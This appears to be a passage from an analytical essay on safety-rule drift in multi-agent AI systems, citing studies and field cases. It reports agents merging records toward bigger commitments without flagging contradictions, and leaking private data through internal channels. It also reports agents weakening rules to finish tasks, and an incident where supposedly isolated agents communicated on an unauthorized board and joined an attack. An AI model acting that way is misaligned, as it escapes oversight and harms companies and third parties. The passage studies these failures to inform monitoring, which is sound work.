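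Every combination had an attractor in this sense. The pull was weakest when models only rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and fell quickly to almost zero. This drift was an improvement, at least for most purposes, so a pull in the weights is not always toward laxity.

The slope $s$ plays the role of $\lambda$ in the equation for drift that levels off, but covers 50 steps instead of one. If the pull is the same at every step, $s = 0.2$ means a $\lambda$ of about 0.97, so each copy closes only 3% of the remaining gap per step. A test of one or two hand-overs would probably miss such a small change. Short tests can also mislead. When models in a study by Perez and colleagues wrote texts inspired by earlier ones, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

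However, the strength $s$ doesn't show whether a text moved gradually, because a text that jumped most of the way at the first copy and then stayed there would give the same value. Perez and colleagues partly address this by comparing the texts after one step with those after many, and in most cases the difference grew. The straight line also fits some data badly. With both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores ended up in two clusters, which suggests two attractors, and the line can represent only one.

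Iterated learning theory predicts this kind of convergence for agents that learn from each other's output, though Perez and colleagues don't adopt its assumption that models have priors as people do. The comparison between tasks suggests that, in an office, a lockout rule that agents rephrase at each shift change should drift less than a running discussion of the rule that each shift continues. If the harness passes on the exact wording, the rule doesn't change at all. The experiments used small or older models, though, and nobody measured whether the copied texts kept their meaning.

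### What researchers have measured in working teams

In ordinary work, agents hand tasks to each other and combine what they receive. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in companies, ran 150 episodes with ten models. In each episode, information about a sales deal passed through several agents. In 50 of them, an agent had to merge a customer record and a deal summary that disagreed. In 41 of these 50, the agent chose the version that committed the company to more, and in the other nine it chose the more cautious version. It never reported the contradiction, although that was an option.

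Because merges are biased 82% to 18% in one direction, errors would mostly add up over a long series of hand-overs, rather than partly cancel as they would if merges went either way by chance. *EAIR* includes one episode in which an approval developed gradually over five hand-overs. Other steps in the process can stop this, and they caught the error before it reached a customer in 60 of the 96 episodes with signs of drift. A weak rule about merging also reduced the number of episodes that ended with a distorted message to the customer from nine in 30 to five, while the team sent just as many messages. But each episode was a single task, so these numbers don't show whether the next deal would go worse.

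For *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), researchers placed agents with extreme views in groups of ordinary ones and measured after each round how far the group had moved toward those views. In a simulated financial crisis, the groups moved steadily over all five rounds. In a simulated epidemic, more than 96% of the movement came in the first round. In another test, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved almost as far as the other groups in the first round. They then moved most of the way back, and the ordinary agents' shift fell from 2.46 to 0.74 on the study's scale.

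The same kind of pressure can produce gradual drift, a sudden jump or a recovery. Claude seemed about as easily led as the other models in the first round but had recovered by the last, so measuring only one of those rounds would have been misleading. The extremists were planted, however, so this is evidence about how groups respond to bad members, not about what identical agents do when left alone.

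*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows, including the labels for correct answers, and has no measurements of running agents. In the simulation, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in teams that drifted. Rath calls these results projections, but the limitations section is confusing because it mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months as if someone had observed real systems. The decline follows from what Rath built into the simulation. The very small p-values don't change that, because the designer of a simulation can make its results as consistent as they like.

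Rath's proposed index could still be useful to someone running real agents. It combines 12 measures, such as whether an agent gives similar answers to equivalent requests over time, how often agents agree, and how often people have to step in. It measures change from an early baseline, so it might also flag a group of agents that had improved.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies forms of constraint drift and includes some data. It defines constraint drift as a safety rule losing force while a team of agents carries out a task, even though the rule may still be in the prompt. This can happen in memory, for example when a ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes advice to clean up irrelevant files. It can also happen when one agent delegates more authority than it has, when private information passes through an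 internal channel, when nobody can reconstruct why an action was allowed, or when agents weaken a rule to finish the job.

The data come from 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams that handled private information. Forbidden information appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of runs' internal messages and 46.7% of runs' shared memory. Filtering the final output cut its rate to 2.9% but left the other two unchanged. These results are good evidence that an office should inspect what its agents tell each other as well as what they tell the crews. They aren't evidence of drift, because a team that leaked at the same rate from its first day would produce the same figures.

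*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, offers only a classification on this point, but it is the closest to the office's problem. It describes shared-understanding drift, in which agents in a common environment keep adapting to each other until their vocabulary and conventions no longer match the facts or the task. No single error starts it, and each agent may reason correctly from what it has read. For instance, one shift might call a four-minute job "short", the next might allow five minutes because four was short, and the agents would all still agree on what the word means. Reid and colleagues recommend defining key terms in the prompt and regularly checking shared facts against an outside source. They also note that existing tests measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, not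 how firmly they hold it afterwards.

### Cases from the field

Reid and colleagues illustrate their category with the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent was asked to look it up and created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

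This shows how a shared store can make a mistake look like evidence without anyone sending a message. The false belief appeared almost at once and nobody managed to correct it, so it looks more like a step change than gradual drift. The group was also mixed, so the case can't show what identical agents do. If anything, it weakens the hope that different models will catch each other's errors.

Emergence AI reports that it has run simulated worlds of agents for 15 days. Runs that long could reveal changes that short tests miss. But to attribute a change to contact between agents, a company would also have to run the same agents separately for 15 days. Ideally, an outside group would repeat the experiment.

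The largest case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The following month, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Agents can therefore be connected when the people running them believe they are not, so the premise that nothing carries over needs checking. The incident doesn't by itself show gradual drift. Showing that would require measuring the agents' behavior on the same task before and during the exchange, and comparing it with the behavior of agents that had no board.

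### Whether uniformity helps

A hundred human supervisors will make different mistakes, and some of them will notice the others'. To see how much of this survives with identical agents, suppose that $n$ agents each judge the risk of the same job. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

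With 100 agents and independent errors, the variance of the average error is $0.01\sigma^2$. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance is about $0.90\sigma^2$, and the 100 agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. Adding more copies hardly helps in either correlated case, because the first term doesn't depend on $n$. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share. The formula leaves out such a bias because it assumes that errors average zero.

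As with a majority vote among copies, $\rho$ is low if the errors are random and high if the model always misreads certain requests.

The same goes for agents that review each other. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 2% of forbidden requests, and a second copy must agree before the crew can go ahead. If their errors are independent, both wrongly approve 0.04% of forbidden requests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both wrongly approve about 1.8%, so the reviewer catches only about a tenth of the first agent's mistakes.

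Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and others' study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

Correlated errors can stay the same for years, so they don't amount to drift on their own. Agents that share a file can drift together because changes to the file move all their standards at once. In the made-up log described earlier, each approval raises the approval rate by one percentage point from a start of 10%. Suppose ten agents handle ten requests each. If every agent keeps its own log, their expected approval rate afterward is about 11%. If they share one log, it records all hundred requests, and the expected rate is about 27%. Sharing a log speeds up both the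 office's learning and its drift by the same mechanism.

A reviewer that reads the shared log would relax its standards along with the agents it reviews, and the office would lose one of the advantages of constant agents.

Identical agents also have advantages. If they read the same text, they can't diverge from one another, so crews won't learn to wait for the lenient agent. (Agents with separate memories can diverge, as those on Moltbook apparently did.) An engineer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them. The office can also keep one copy that has the original prompt and never sees the log. That copy will keep judging as they all did in the first month, which no human colleague is guaranteed to do. If it starts to disagree with the others about the same requests, the cause must be the log or chance.

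### Groups with and without a shared store

None of these studies followed a group of identical agents under a safety rule both with and without a shared store. Researchers could do this by simulating offices of ten agents each, all with the same strict prompt and the same requests. In some offices the agents would share one log of decisions, and in others each agent would keep its own. After the same amount of time in each office, the researchers would give copies of each log to fresh agents and send them test requests.

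If approvals rose equally in both kinds of office, the agents would be drifting in parallel, and keeping them apart wouldn't help. If approvals rose only with the shared log, the cause could be either the agents' influence on one another or the speed at which the log grows, because a shared log fills up ten times as fast. To distinguish these, the researchers would need offices where the log grows at the same speed but records decisions by agents that never read it. In the made-up example, such a log would gain about ten approvals over a hundred requests and raise the rate to 20%. The shared log would raise it to 27%, and the extra seven points would come from agents responding to their own group's growing leniency.

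A seven-point difference would be three to four times its standard error with a hundred offices of each kind and twenty test answers per office, assuming offices of the same kind differ by about ten points. A fourth set of offices could each use models from several companies with a shared log. If those offices drifted as far as the uniform ones, buying agents from different suppliers would be a poor safeguard, and managers would do better to limit what goes into the log.
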